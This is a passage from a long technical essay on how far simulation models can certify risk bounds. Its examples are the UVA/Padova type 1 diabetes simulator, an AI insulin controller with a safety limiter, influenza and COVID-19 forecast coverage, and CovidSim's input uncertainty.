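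The 2013 version replaces V₁X with V₁X(1 + *r* × risk). The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's usual fasting level, increases as glucose falls below that level, and stops increasing at 60 mg/dl. The new version also includes glucagon, a hormone that counteracts low glucose by making the liver release more.

To test the new equation, the developers used data from 32 people with type 1 diabetes whose blood sugar had been lowered steadily to 50 mg/dl. They lacked tracer measurements for these people, so they had to put the equation into a simpler model than the simulator's. They fitted this model to the readings down to 60 mg/dl and used it to predict the lower ones. As the developers had expected, the predictions were too low, because the simpler model leaves out the body's defences against low blood sugar. The result supports the direction of the correction but provides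 little evidence about its size, since a correction twice as large would also have given predictions that were too low.

Another change made the virtual patients more plausible but possibly less useful for estimating rare harms. Random sampling sometimes produces combinations of constants that no real body would have, so the 2013 version discards virtual patients whose distance from the average, on a standard measure, is above the 95th percentile. Some of the discarded patients are presumably impossible, but others may only be unusual. Someone who wants to show that a dose harms fewer than one patient in a thousand can't leave out the most unusual 5%.

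### From one meal to one day

Dalla Man and colleagues state that the developers had validated the 2008 and 2013 versions, and the FDA had accepted them, only for a single meal. Users could simulate several meals in a row, but the results would not be realistic, because each virtual patient responded to breakfast and dinner in the same way. The 2009 paper had nevertheless illustrated the simulator with three days of three meals each. Thirty-two academic research groups had used the 2008 version by 2013, and 63 journal articles had reported results from it.

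Visentin's thesis tested both versions against a trial of 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, each of whom spent two 22-hour periods in hospital. In the first test, the 100 virtual adults received the same meals and insulin as each real patient, to see whether the glucose of at least one followed a similar course. The second test was whether the simulated results as a group had the same distribution as the real ones. The second is the more demanding test for estimating risk, because finding a match for every patient shows that the simulator can produce such people, but not how common they are. *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2016) reports that the simulator represented the patients in a clinical trial, but that nobody had yet fitted it to data from people with type 1 diabetes.

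*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2017 version, in which virtual patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day and some patients have the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose before waking. The developers also updated the simulated sensor errors and added newer kinds of insulin. They say these changes extend the simulator's valid range from a single meal to a single day. The thesis bases its model of daily variation on data from 20 people who ate tracer-labelled meals over three days.

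Over months, a real patient has to cope with illness, stress and exercise. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists rigid treatment of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein as remaining weaknesses of the simulator's 2017 version.

### Reproducing a randomised trial

A newer method, called replay, builds a simulator for each patient from that patient's recorded glucose, insulin and meals, then recalculates what would have happened under a different treatment. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (2024) tested this on a randomised trial in which the same people used two kinds of artificial pancreas, one fully automatic and one hybrid, which still relies on the user to report meals. The researchers built replay simulators from 64 person-system pairings, switched each virtual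 patient to the other system, and compared the simulated outcome with the real one.

This is close to the test that certification needs, because the model had to predict the effect of an intervention that was not in the data it was built from. For the share of time spent in the target range, it did very well:

| System | Simulated time in range | Observed time in range |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 84.89% | 84.31% |
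| Fully automatic | 76.58% | 77.41% |

Time above the range also passed the study's equivalence test, but time below the range failed. An equivalence test assumes that simulation and reality differ by a clinically important amount and passes only if the data rule this out, so failing doesn't prove that the simulation was badly wrong. Low blood sugar is uncommon in such trials, and there may have been too little of it to tell. An index that combines how often and how far glucose falls did pass, so the method captured at least part of the risk.

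A regulator would still have no basis for bounding time below the range, the outcome that can kill someone overnight. The confidence intervals for time in range allowed errors of about four percentage points, which is small compared with 84 per cent, but doctors usually aim to keep total time below 70 mg/dl under 4 per cent. These figures are also averages. Even if all 64 pairings had been independent and the simulation had been right about a dangerous low in every one, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate at nearly 5 per cent.

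Replay has been more successful for choosing treatments that people then test. Balmus and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 72 patients in which replay simulations adjusted the settings of an artificial pancreas every two weeks. According to the University of Virginia's *UVA’s artificial pancreas uses ‘digital twin’ tech to improve diabetes control*, users' time in range rose from 72 to 77 per cent over six months. The optimizer's curse can't inflate that figure, because it comes from the patients' sensors rather than the model's estimates.

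### The rules for judging medical models

When the FDA accepted the simulator in 2008, no general standard existed for deciding whether a medical model was credible. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one for medical devices, V&V 40, in 2018. That standard introduced the idea of a context of use, and the FDA based its 2023 nine-step procedure on the standard. The FDA's guidance also describes eight categories of evidence. One of them, population-based validation, compares the results of a virtual population with clinical data for a real one, without matching individual patients. The guidance gives no specific advice on how to generate the virtual population.

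The main document for drugs is now ICH M15. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug companies, adopted it in January 2026. M15 covers models in drug development generally, and regulators in the US, Europe and elsewhere share it. It resembles the FDA guidance in most respects, but also covers how far the use of a model departs from what regulators normally expect. Replacing a clinical trial with virtual patients is a large departure. For high-risk uses, M15 says that testing the model against independent data may be essential.

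These rules cover the right questions, but they don't specify how small an error has to be, and modellers have not yet had much practice applying them. For each of five organs, Balmus and colleagues chose the study that came closest to meeting M15. Only the heart study defined its context of use. The pancreas study used the UVA/Padova simulator to compare fast-acting insulins. Its simulated insulin levels matched experiments, but the same experiments had supplied the calibration data. The reviewers conclude that the rules remain largely untested on models that link cells, tissues and whole organs.

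### AI-proposed doses behind a safety limiter

Some researchers now use the simulator to train AI systems, by trial and error, to choose insulin doses. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety limiter, which is much like a small version of guaranteed safe AI. A neural network proposes doses. A second network, trained on the glucose and insulin data the first generates, predicts how several possible sequences of doses would affect glucose. The limiter rejects any sequence predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dl, and the system uses the best of the rest. If none remains, a simpler safety controller chooses the dose.

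In the simulator, adults spent 72.51 per cent of the time in the target range, an increase of 2.54 per cent over the same kind of AI without these additions, and severe highs and lows were no more frequent. This is a useful engineering result, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk is bounded. The limiter compares a predicted glucose value with a threshold, and doesn't calculate the probability that the true value will be lower. If the prediction is 60 mg/dl and typical errors are 15 mg/dl, the dose passes even though a dangerous low is quite likely. The prediction network is also a trained black box, with the least data about doses that the AI has rarely tried.

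The simulator supplied both the training data and the test, so an error in it would affect the AI system, the limiter and the reported result together. The limiter operates when blood sugar is low, which is also when the simulator has been least accurate. The paper also describes the simulator as approved by the FDA, which overstates what the agency accepted.

A firm limit on the dose would need much less modelling. The paper's formula allows the AI to request up to 5 units of insulin a minute, which would deliver an average virtual adult's daily requirement in under ten minutes. A pump that physically could not exceed a much lower hourly total would prevent the worst overdoses, no matter how wrong the glucose model was. It would not prevent every overdose, because insulin needs differ so much between people, and the same person needs far more after a large meal than during the night.

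### Models of how cells respond to gene changes

The insulin simulator at least starts from equations that account for where the glucose goes. Biologists have no comparable equations for a whole cell, where thousands of genes affect one another. Several groups have instead trained deep-learning models on measurements from many cells, hoping to predict how every gene's activity changes when an experimenter turns one or two genes up or down.

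Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven of these models with very simple alternatives in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. One experiment used cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. One simple alternative, which added the measured effects of the two single changes, had smaller errors than every deep-learning model.

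Adding up the effects of single changes can't predict an interaction, where two changes together do something that neither would suggest alone. Models would be most useful for predicting interactions, but the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a baseline that predicted no change in the cell. In a separate test on genes that were never altered in the training data, none of the deep-learning models consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average effect of the changes in that data.

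Those results apply to the models available at the time, and better ones may follow, but the gap between the two fields is large. The insulin simulator predicts one quantity, which a sensor can measure every five minutes, and its structure still had to be corrected after human trials began. A cell model has to predict thousands of quantities, and measuring them usually destroys the cell, so researchers usually can't measure the same cell before and after a change. For certifying a gene therapy, predicting interactions would matter most, because two changes that each looked safe when tested alone could be harmful together.

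## How often epidemic forecasts and scenario projections contained the truth

Epidemics depend on human behaviour and on viruses that mutate, so they are harder to model than one person's blood sugar. But epidemic modellers have a much longer record of checked predictions. Public health agencies publish weekly forecasts with stated probabilities, and these can be checked against hospital counts a few weeks later.

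A forecast predicts what will happen, so it has to allow for everything that might change in the meantime. A scenario projection predicts what would happen under stated assumptions, for example that 80 per cent of adults take a vaccine and no new variant appears. Forecasts usually extend up to four weeks ahead, and projections several months. A hospital deciding whether to open 20 extra beds needs only a forecast of admissions, because the beds won't change how many people catch influenza. A government considering school closures needs one projection with the closures and one without.

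### How a hub combines models

A forecasting hub asks independent teams to predict the same quantities in the same format, then combines their predictions into one, called an ensemble. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a hub for influenza, and about 30 teams contributed to it in 2024–25. Each team submits a list of quantiles, such as the number of hospital admissions that it thinks the actual count has a 5 per cent chance of falling below.

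Suppose one model gives a 90 per cent probability that next week's admissions will be between 50 and 70, and another gives the same probability to a range of 110 to 130. Combining them by averaging the ends of the ranges gives 80 to 100, which makes sense if both models are noisy estimates of the same thing. The linear opinion pool instead averages the probabilities that the models give to each value. Its 90 per cent range runs from just over 50 to just under 130, with almost no probability in the middle. The pool is better when the models represent rival hypotheses, and safer for certification, because it still shows that the models disagree.

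Hubs have gained little from giving more weight to the teams that have done best. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested six weighting schemes on three seasons of FluSight forecasts. At least one scheme beat the plain median of the teams' forecasts each season, but no scheme did so consistently. FluSight's ensemble has still ranked among the top forecasts every year, according to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, while no one type of model has consistently beaten the others.

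### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals, is easy to calculate but also easy to game. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90 per cent by predicting "between zero and a million" nine weeks out of ten and something absurd in the tenth. Hubs therefore also use the weighted interval score, which penalises both width and misses. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

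IS = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

With *K* intervals, a median forecast *m* and an outcome *o*, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [½|*o* − *m*| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (*K* + ½),

and lower is better. Suppose two forecasters both predict a median of 100 admissions, but one gives a 90 per cent interval of 80 to 120 and the other 60 to 160. Here *K* is 1 and α is 0.1.

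| 90% interval | Score if 108 patients arrive | Score if 144 patients arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 4 | 32 |
| 60 to 160 | 6 | 18 |

When 144 patients arrive, the count is 24 above the narrow interval's upper limit, so the interval score is 40 + 20 × 24 = 520. Multiplying this by 0.05 gives 26. Adding half the median's error, which is 22, gives 48, and dividing by 1.5 gives 32. The narrow forecast therefore scores better than the other forecast in a quiet week but much worse in a busy one.

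The score is a good way to compare forecasters, but it doesn't measure a hospital's risk. It penalises a forecast that is 30 admissions too high as much as one that is 30 too low, whereas a hospital with 130 free beds runs short only if more than 130 patients arrive. The more relevant measure for that hospital is how often admissions exceed the upper end of the interval.

### Projections months ahead

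The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, nationally and by state, for the next 12 to 52 weeks. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton et al., 2023) compared the projections with what happened.

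Each round had four scenarios, which in most rounds combined two uncertainties at two levels each, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. The organisers usually tried to choose levels on either side of the true value. The true value fell between the chosen levels for 14 of the 19 uncertainties that the researchers could check afterwards.

A projection can fail because its assumptions were wrong or because its model was. To isolate the models' errors, Howerton and colleagues tested them only on "plausible scenario-weeks". They discarded the weeks in a round after an unforeseen variant became dominant in the US, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the one or two scenarios closest to reality, leaving 31 per cent of all scenario-weeks.

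Within this favourable selection, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained 79 per cent of case counts, 80 per cent of hospital admissions and 78 per cent of deaths. The median coverage of the individual models was 40 per cent for cases and 42 per cent for admissions and deaths. Intervals that should have missed 5 per cent of the time therefore missed about 20 per cent of the time for the ensemble and about 60 per cent for a typical model. A verifier that trusted such a model would have understated the chance of a miss by a factor of about 12. This overconfidence isn't limited to the pandemic. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found in its *season summary 2025* that most models' 95 per cent intervals had poor coverage, which suggests that their extreme quantiles were too close together.

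Projections sometimes missed even when their assumptions were about right. In two rounds in the summer of 2021, the scenarios' assumptions about the Delta variant's transmissibility bracketed most estimates, yet the ensemble missed both the timing and the size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that waned unexpectedly fast and people changing their behaviour when cases were low. In a later round, the models disagreed sharply even though they all assumed the same average duration of immunity, because some were very sensitive to how immunity declined. The ensemble did much better on the first Omicron wave, over a three-month horizon. By then the teams had early data from South Africa, and the variant evaded immunity so well that differences in immunity between places mattered less.

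The projections were weakest when cases, admissions or deaths were increasing. The ensemble's median correctly classified 43 per cent of outcomes as increasing, flat or decreasing, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. But it identified only 24 per cent of the increases and projected a decrease for another 23 per cent. Using the ensemble's 95th percentile instead of the median would have identified 46 per cent of the increases, but with more false alarms in flat periods.

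These projections were still better than assuming that nothing would change. For hospital admissions, the ensemble's weighted interval score was 39 per cent lower than that of a rule that kept admissions at their current level, but 41 per cent higher than that of four-week-ahead forecasts, which mostly used more recent data.

Unforeseen variants broke the assumptions in 7 of the 14 public rounds, at a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projection period. The organisers cancelled another round because Omicron appeared before they could release it. Three variants, Alpha, Delta and Omicron, caused all these failures, so the seven broken rounds are not seven independent tests. The last four rounds considered hypothetical variants or varying levels of immune escape, and the researchers treated these scenarios as valid throughout. Broader scenarios are a sensible fix, but nobody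 had the data to check whether those assumptions about immune escape were right.

### Forecasts a few weeks ahead

Two weeks is usually too short for a new variant to change an epidemic completely. During the winter of 2024–25, the UK Health Security Agency sent the health service weekly forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza admissions in England for the next 14 days. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, found that the 90 per cent intervals often contained close to 90 per cent of the recorded outcomes, both nationally and locally. For influenza the share was usually above 90 per cent, but it dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

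The reported coverage leaves out the weeks around Christmas and New Year, when the agency and its users had agreed to pause the forecasts. Influenza peaked during the pause, and the models performed poorly when the researchers later ran them for those weeks. Hospitals were under great pressure at the time and had only old forecasts to rely on.

FluSight's forecasts cover the current week and the next three. Frutos and colleagues report how often the 95 per cent intervals of its operational ensemble contained the outcome:

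| Season | US total | States and territories |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 91.7% | 91.4% |

Of these seasons, the forecasts did worst in the one when influenza arrived unusually early. Even in 2023–24, when the timing was ordinary, coverage dropped to its lowest at the peak of admissions, on 30 December, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. The ensemble's 50 per cent interval also missed the rise in November and the fall in January.

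*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in about 100,000 predictions of daily COVID-19 cases, made up to 28 days ahead between 2020 and 2022. The forecasts performed worst when the epidemic was changing quickly, such as around its peaks.

Forecasters can raise coverage by widening their intervals. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that, in the winter of 2025, 95 per cent intervals for the next 28 days contained between 97.7 and 99.6 per cent of outcomes. The researchers considered the forecasts too cautious, although a few rounds were still consistently too high or too low. For certification, intervals that are too wide are better than intervals that are too narrow, but a hospital that relies on the upper end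 of a very wide interval may keep beds empty that other patients need.

### The 2025–26 influenza season

The following northern winter, forecasters faced an influenza virus that had changed. A new branch of H3N2, one of the types of influenza A that circulate among people, had mutations that made existing antibodies less effective. This branch, subclade K, made up 90.5 per cent of the H3N2 viruses that CDC had genetically characterised by late December 2025.

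On 10 December 2025, the FluSight ensemble gave a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 US flu hospital admissions for the week ending 27 December, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025). Although the top of the range was about five times the bottom, hospitals reported 33,301 admissions, 24 per cent above the top, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*. Admissions rose to nearly 40,000 before falling to 27,428 in the week ending 10 January, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions dip* (2026).

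One miss is weak evidence about coverage, since even a perfect 95 per cent interval misses occasionally. But CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) warned that forecasts had become less accurate in recent weeks while admissions were rising, and advised greater caution in interpreting them. The same update forecast 18,100 to 64,300 admissions for the week ending 24 January. A hospital preparing for the upper figure would need more than three times as many influenza beds as one preparing for the lower.

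*Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* (Hay, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2026) compared that season with 11 others. Influenza grew fastest in the week of 29 September, at least seven weeks earlier than in any of the other seasons. The virus might have evaded some of the population's immunity, been more transmissible, or simply started spreading earlier. The early data were compatible with all three explanations, but the consequences for hospitals were very different. In the paper's model, a 5 per cent loss of existing immunity raised the peak by 23 per cent compared with a baseline resembling 2022–23. Starting a month earlier, with no change in the virus, lowered the peak by 37 per cent.

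The researchers tuned this model by hand, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but they illustrate a real difficulty. As with the simple machine and its friction, more data of the same kind would not have distinguished between the explanations in October.

The same influenza subclade produced a December surge above the forecast range in the US and a milder season than many had feared in Britain. Cases in England peaked below the level of 2022–23. *The ‘Super Flu’ That Wasn’t* (Makhoul, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospital admissions in Scotland peaked at 1,054, compared with 1,600 the winter before.

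### Why the misses cluster at turning points

In most weeks of a flu season, the count changes little from the week before, so almost any sensible forecast does well. FluSight's baseline carries the latest count forward and adds a margin based on past week-to-week changes. In 2023–24, its 95 per cent intervals contained 84.9 per cent of the US totals, not far below the ensemble's 90.7 per cent. Much of the coverage in such a season comes from weeks when hospitals have little to decide.

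As with the heatwave days, average coverage can be high even when coverage is low in a few weeks. If coverage is 98 per cent in ordinary weeks but 50 per cent in the four weeks when admissions start to climb sharply or peak, it still averages about 92 per cent over a 30-week season. A hospital that waits for admissions to rise before deciding whether to postpone surgery will use the forecasts mostly in those four weeks.

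Rises are hard to forecast because infections multiply, so errors in the estimated growth rate compound. Hay and colleagues put England's peak growth rate in 2025 at between 0.47 and 0.84 a week on a logarithmic scale. At a constant rate, 100 cases would have become between 256 and 534 two weeks later. Hospital data also lag behind infections, because people fall ill some days before they need a bed and reporting takes more time. Peaks are hard to forecast because it is hard to tell from the counts when too few susceptible people will remain for growth to continue. Growth can also end when schools close for a holiday.

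The misses also tend to happen in many places at once. If influenza arrives early, it usually does so across a whole region, so when one hospital runs out of beds, nearby hospitals may have none to spare.

### What a hospital could certify

Suppose an AI system that schedules routine surgery proposes to fill 40 beds two weeks from now. To avoid running short of beds for influenza patients, the hospital agrees only if the remaining beds would cover the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval in the forecast of influenza admissions. If the intervals were perfectly calibrated, admissions would exceed that upper limit 2.5 per cent of the time.

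The US record supports a weaker limit. Between 8 and 9 per cent of outcomes fell outside the intervals in the last two seasons, and about 19 per cent did in 2022–23. Some of those outcomes were probably below the interval, where they would do no harm, but a cautious regulator could count them all. The limit would then be about one in ten for a season like the last two and one in five for a season like 2022–23. Since nobody knows in advance which kind of season is coming, a cautious hospital would use one in five.

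Even that limit is an average over a season and over whole states. It doesn't hold for the week when admissions start to climb, and one hospital's numbers fluctuate more than a state's, so the hospital would need to check the forecasts against its own records. It could still reasonably approve the plan if it can postpone the operations at a few days' notice, with each week's new counts and forecast serving as the monitor and postponement as the backup.

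A miss rate limit of one in a thousand can't be verified in practice. At 30 forecasts a season, the 3/*n* rule would require 100 winters without a miss. Adding more hospitals wouldn't shorten that by much, because their errors are correlated.

Six months ahead, even a target of one in five is too ambitious. Unforeseen variants invalidated the assumptions in half of the Scenario Modeling Hub's rounds, and when the assumptions held, the ensemble's intervals for admissions missed the observed values 20 per cent of the time. With P(invalid) at 50 per cent, the earlier inequality gives a bound of 70 per cent. The calculation is rough because the rounds differed in length and the pandemic produced unusually disruptive variants. It is also optimistic in one respect, because the researchers chose the plausible scenarios in hindsight, whereas a hospital would have to choose in advance.

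Seasonal influenza is less volatile, and some long-range predictions about it come true. In August 2025, CDC expected the winter's combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (another common respiratory virus) to be within 20 per cent of the previous winter's. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, it was 15 per cent lower. CDC had also expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar or higher, but it was less than half the previous one. The combined prediction was still correct because influenza accounted for most admissions.

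A six-month forecast may need information that does not exist yet. *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (2026) reports that CDC first identified subclade K in June 2025, after the vaccine viruses for that winter had been chosen. Subclade K made up less than 1 per cent of the viruses in its group in early July and 94 per cent in Europe by mid-December. More computing in June could not have supplied the missing data, so the model error was irreducible for a decision that had to be made then.

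The current influenza season also started unexpectedly early. By 17 October 2026, the cumulative US hospitalisation rate for influenza was more than ten times what it had been a year earlier, and the highest for that point in the season since at least 2010–11. Becker's Hospital Review's *how flu admissions compare to past seasons* (2026) reports that researchers have linked the early start to a single mutation, this time in H1N1. In April, a hospital could have calculated how many beds it would need if influenza arrived that early, but it had no sound way to limit how probable such an early arrival was.

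## CovidSim and the predicted effects of epidemic interventions

The effect of closing schools on deaths is the difference between how many people die with schools closed and how many would have died with them open. A government that closes schools can observe only the first number, so it can't check a predicted effect the way a hospital can check a forecast of admissions by waiting two weeks.

A model can forecast well and still get that difference wrong. Suppose each infected person infects three others at the start of an epidemic, then schools close, people become more careful, and the number falls to 1.62. In one model, the closures cut the number by 40 per cent and people's caution cuts it by a further 10 per cent. In another, the two percentages are swapped. Both give 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62, so their forecasts are identical while the schools stay shut. If the schools reopen and people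 stay careful, the first model predicts 2.7 and the second 1.8.

The replay method for insulin could be checked against a randomised trial in which the same people used both systems. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* explains why such a check is rarely possible for epidemic policy. Governments introduce measures in response to case counts, combine them in many ways and enforce them to different degrees. Researchers also can't randomly assign individuals to most of these measures, though they can for masks.

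### How CovidSim represents a policy

CovidSim is an agent-based model, meaning that it simulates individual people and their contacts. Researchers at Imperial College London adapted it from a pandemic influenza model, and the UK government relied on it in part when setting its COVID-19 policy in March 2020. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) presented the results that month.

The model places simulated people in households using census data, then assigns them to schools and workplaces of realistic sizes, at realistic commuting distances. With the chosen settings, about a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. The team set its initial value at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0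 to 2.6.

A policy enters the model as a change in how often people meet:

| Policy | Assumed change in contacts | Who complies |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms stay home for 7 days | 75% fewer outside the household | 70% |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | Twice as many at home, 75% fewer in the community | 50% |
| Over-70s keep their distance | 50% fewer at work, 25% more at home, 75% fewer elsewhere | 75% |
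| Everyone keeps their distance | 25% fewer at work, 25% more at home, 75% fewer elsewhere, no change at school | All households |
| Schools and universities close | 50% more at home for students' families, 25% more in the community | All schools, 75% of universities |

The model calculates what happens to the epidemic if contacts fall by 75 per cent, but it doesn't predict whether a social distancing order will reduce them that much. Ferguson and colleagues chose values they considered plausible and mostly pessimistic, and that reproduced effects seen in earlier studies and contact surveys.

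With no measures and no change in behaviour, the model predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The best package of moderate measures would have halved that number, but patients would still have needed at least eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. The report concluded that only much stricter measures, enough to push R below 1, were viable.

That conclusion didn't require an accurate model. If predicted demand is eight times capacity, the model can overstate demand by a factor of five and hospitals still run out of beds. A bounded-risk guarantee requires the model to be accurate in the opposite case, when it predicts that a policy is safe by a small margin.

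### 940 inputs

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) measured how much CovidSim's predictions vary when its inputs are uncertain. CovidSim has 940 inputs, but many, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers varied 60 inputs over the course of the study and narrowed these to 19 for the final analysis. They gave each of the 19 a range in which every value was equally likely. For example, Report 9 had assumed that social distancing would reduce community contacts by 75 per cent, and the researchers let the reduction vary from 65 to 85 per cent.

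Trying just three values of each of 19 inputs in every combination would take 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.2 billion. The researchers had a budget of 3,000 runs per scenario, so they used a method that concentrates the runs on the inputs that matter:

1. Run the model once with every input at a single central value.
2. For each input, run the model at some additional values.
3. Fit a polynomial, a cheap approximation of the model, to the runs already accepted, and measure how badly it predicts each new group of runs.
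4. Accept the group with the largest error, since that is where the approximation most needs improving.
5. Add new candidates, including combinations of inputs that have already proved important, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.
6. Use the final polynomial to calculate the spread of predictions and the share of it due to each input.

The method is efficient because it uses very few runs on inputs that have little effect. However, it tries a combination only after accepting each of its parts, so it could miss two inputs that have no effect alone but a large effect together. The researchers add that they could not have applied it to all 940 inputs.

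The researchers compared the spread of inputs and outputs using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient averaged 19.5 per cent for the inputs. For predicted deaths, it was 61 per cent in a scenario with an initial R of 2.4 and early restrictions, about three times the average for the inputs. This is the "300%" that news reports quoted. In a scenario with an R of 2.6 and later restrictions, the coefficient for predicted deaths was twice the average for the inputs.

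Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths for the first scenario, and the current code predicts 9,500. When the study varied the uncertain inputs, the average prediction was nearly double the current code's figure, and the upper tail reached five or six times Report 9's. Part of that increase may come from input ranges that weren't centred on Report 9's values. For instance, Report 9 assumed that people with symptoms isolate after one day, while the study varied this delay from half a day to three and a half days.

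Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second. One was the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which doctors can measure. The other two were the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before people isolate. Both depend on what people do after a government announces a policy, so little data on them was available in March 2020.

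A single run can therefore be falsely reassuring. In the second scenario, the model reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days with Report 9's settings. With the same policy and reasonable changes to the inputs, it could reach that number in under 200 days.

### Too few deaths

Even these wider ranges did not capture the UK's recorded deaths well in either scenario. In the scenarios closest to what the government did, Report 9 predicted about half the deaths that occurred, according to *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* (2020), a summary from CWI, one of the institutes involved. The simulated epidemic also took off too slowly.

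There are at least two explanations. Edeling and colleagues point to structural error, because CovidSim doesn't explicitly model the spread of the virus within hospitals and care homes, where much of the UK's epidemic took place. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) instead matched the deaths well by running CovidSim independently with an initial R between 3.0 and 3.5, above every value in Report 9. They acknowledge that changes to other settings could also fit the data. The higher R may only be compensating for the lack of explicit spread in care homes.

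Rice and colleagues stress that the model itself didn't fail, since nobody had the right parameter values in early March. That is fair to the modellers, but it wouldn't have helped a regulator, because a certificate issued on 16 March for every R between 2.0 and 2.6 would have left out the R values that later fitted the data best.

The model's predictions are even less certain for individual towns. In Rice and colleagues' runs, the timing of the outbreak varied by days nationally but by months in any one town, so a mayor could not have used the model to certify that a particular town's schools would be safe in May.

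### What did lockdowns achieve?

After the first wave, researchers could at least estimate what the measures had done. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) worked backwards from deaths in 11 countries to the infections that caused them some weeks earlier. Their model let R change only on the dates when a government introduced a measure. It assumed that each measure had the same relative effect in every country, except that the last measure introduced in a country could have a different effect there.

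Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown had reduced R by 81 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 75 to 87, and that all the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths by 4 May. The second figure compares actual deaths with those expected if R had stayed at its initial value. They called this scenario illustrative only, because people would have become more careful even without orders, which would have reduced deaths, while overwhelmed hospitals would have increased them. Their interval for the number of deaths prevented, 2.8 to 3.5 million, doesn't account for either effect.

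Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the code and focused on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. In the model's estimates, a ban on public events reduced R by 71 per cent in Sweden but by less than 2 per cent in the other ten countries. This is probably because the ban was the last measure Sweden introduced, while most of the other countries introduced lockdown last.

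To test this, Soltesz and colleagues changed the dates to equally defensible ones. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either could count as the ban. It moved older students online but kept younger children in school, which may or may not count as a school closure. Each choice made a different measure the last one, and each time the model attributed most of the effect to that measure.

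In a reply published alongside the criticism, Flaxman and colleagues said they had extended the model because countries differed more than early data suggested. They agreed that they could not separate the effects of the individual measures, but maintained that lockdown had the strongest. Both sides accept that the measures together reduced transmission, but a government deciding which one to lift first needs to know their individual effects, which are still in dispute.

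Changing the structure of the model can change the result completely. Imperial's researchers had also built a model for US states that uses records of people's movements instead of the list of policies. When applied to the same European countries, it showed little or no benefit from lockdown. Neither result is conclusive, because the effect of a lockdown order depends on why people stopped travelling. If they stopped before the order, the model based on policies overestimates the order's effect. If they stopped because of the order, a model that already accounts for their movements can underestimate it.

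### Better data and wider intervals

A comparison group helps separate an intervention's effect from other changes. Suppose transmission falls by 40 per cent in a state that issues a stay-at-home order and by 25 per cent in a similar state that doesn't. The difference-in-differences method attributes only the extra 15 percentage points to the order, assuming both states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three kinds of method to US data and found that those without a comparison group tended to overstate the effects, because many people had changed their behaviour voluntarily at the same time.

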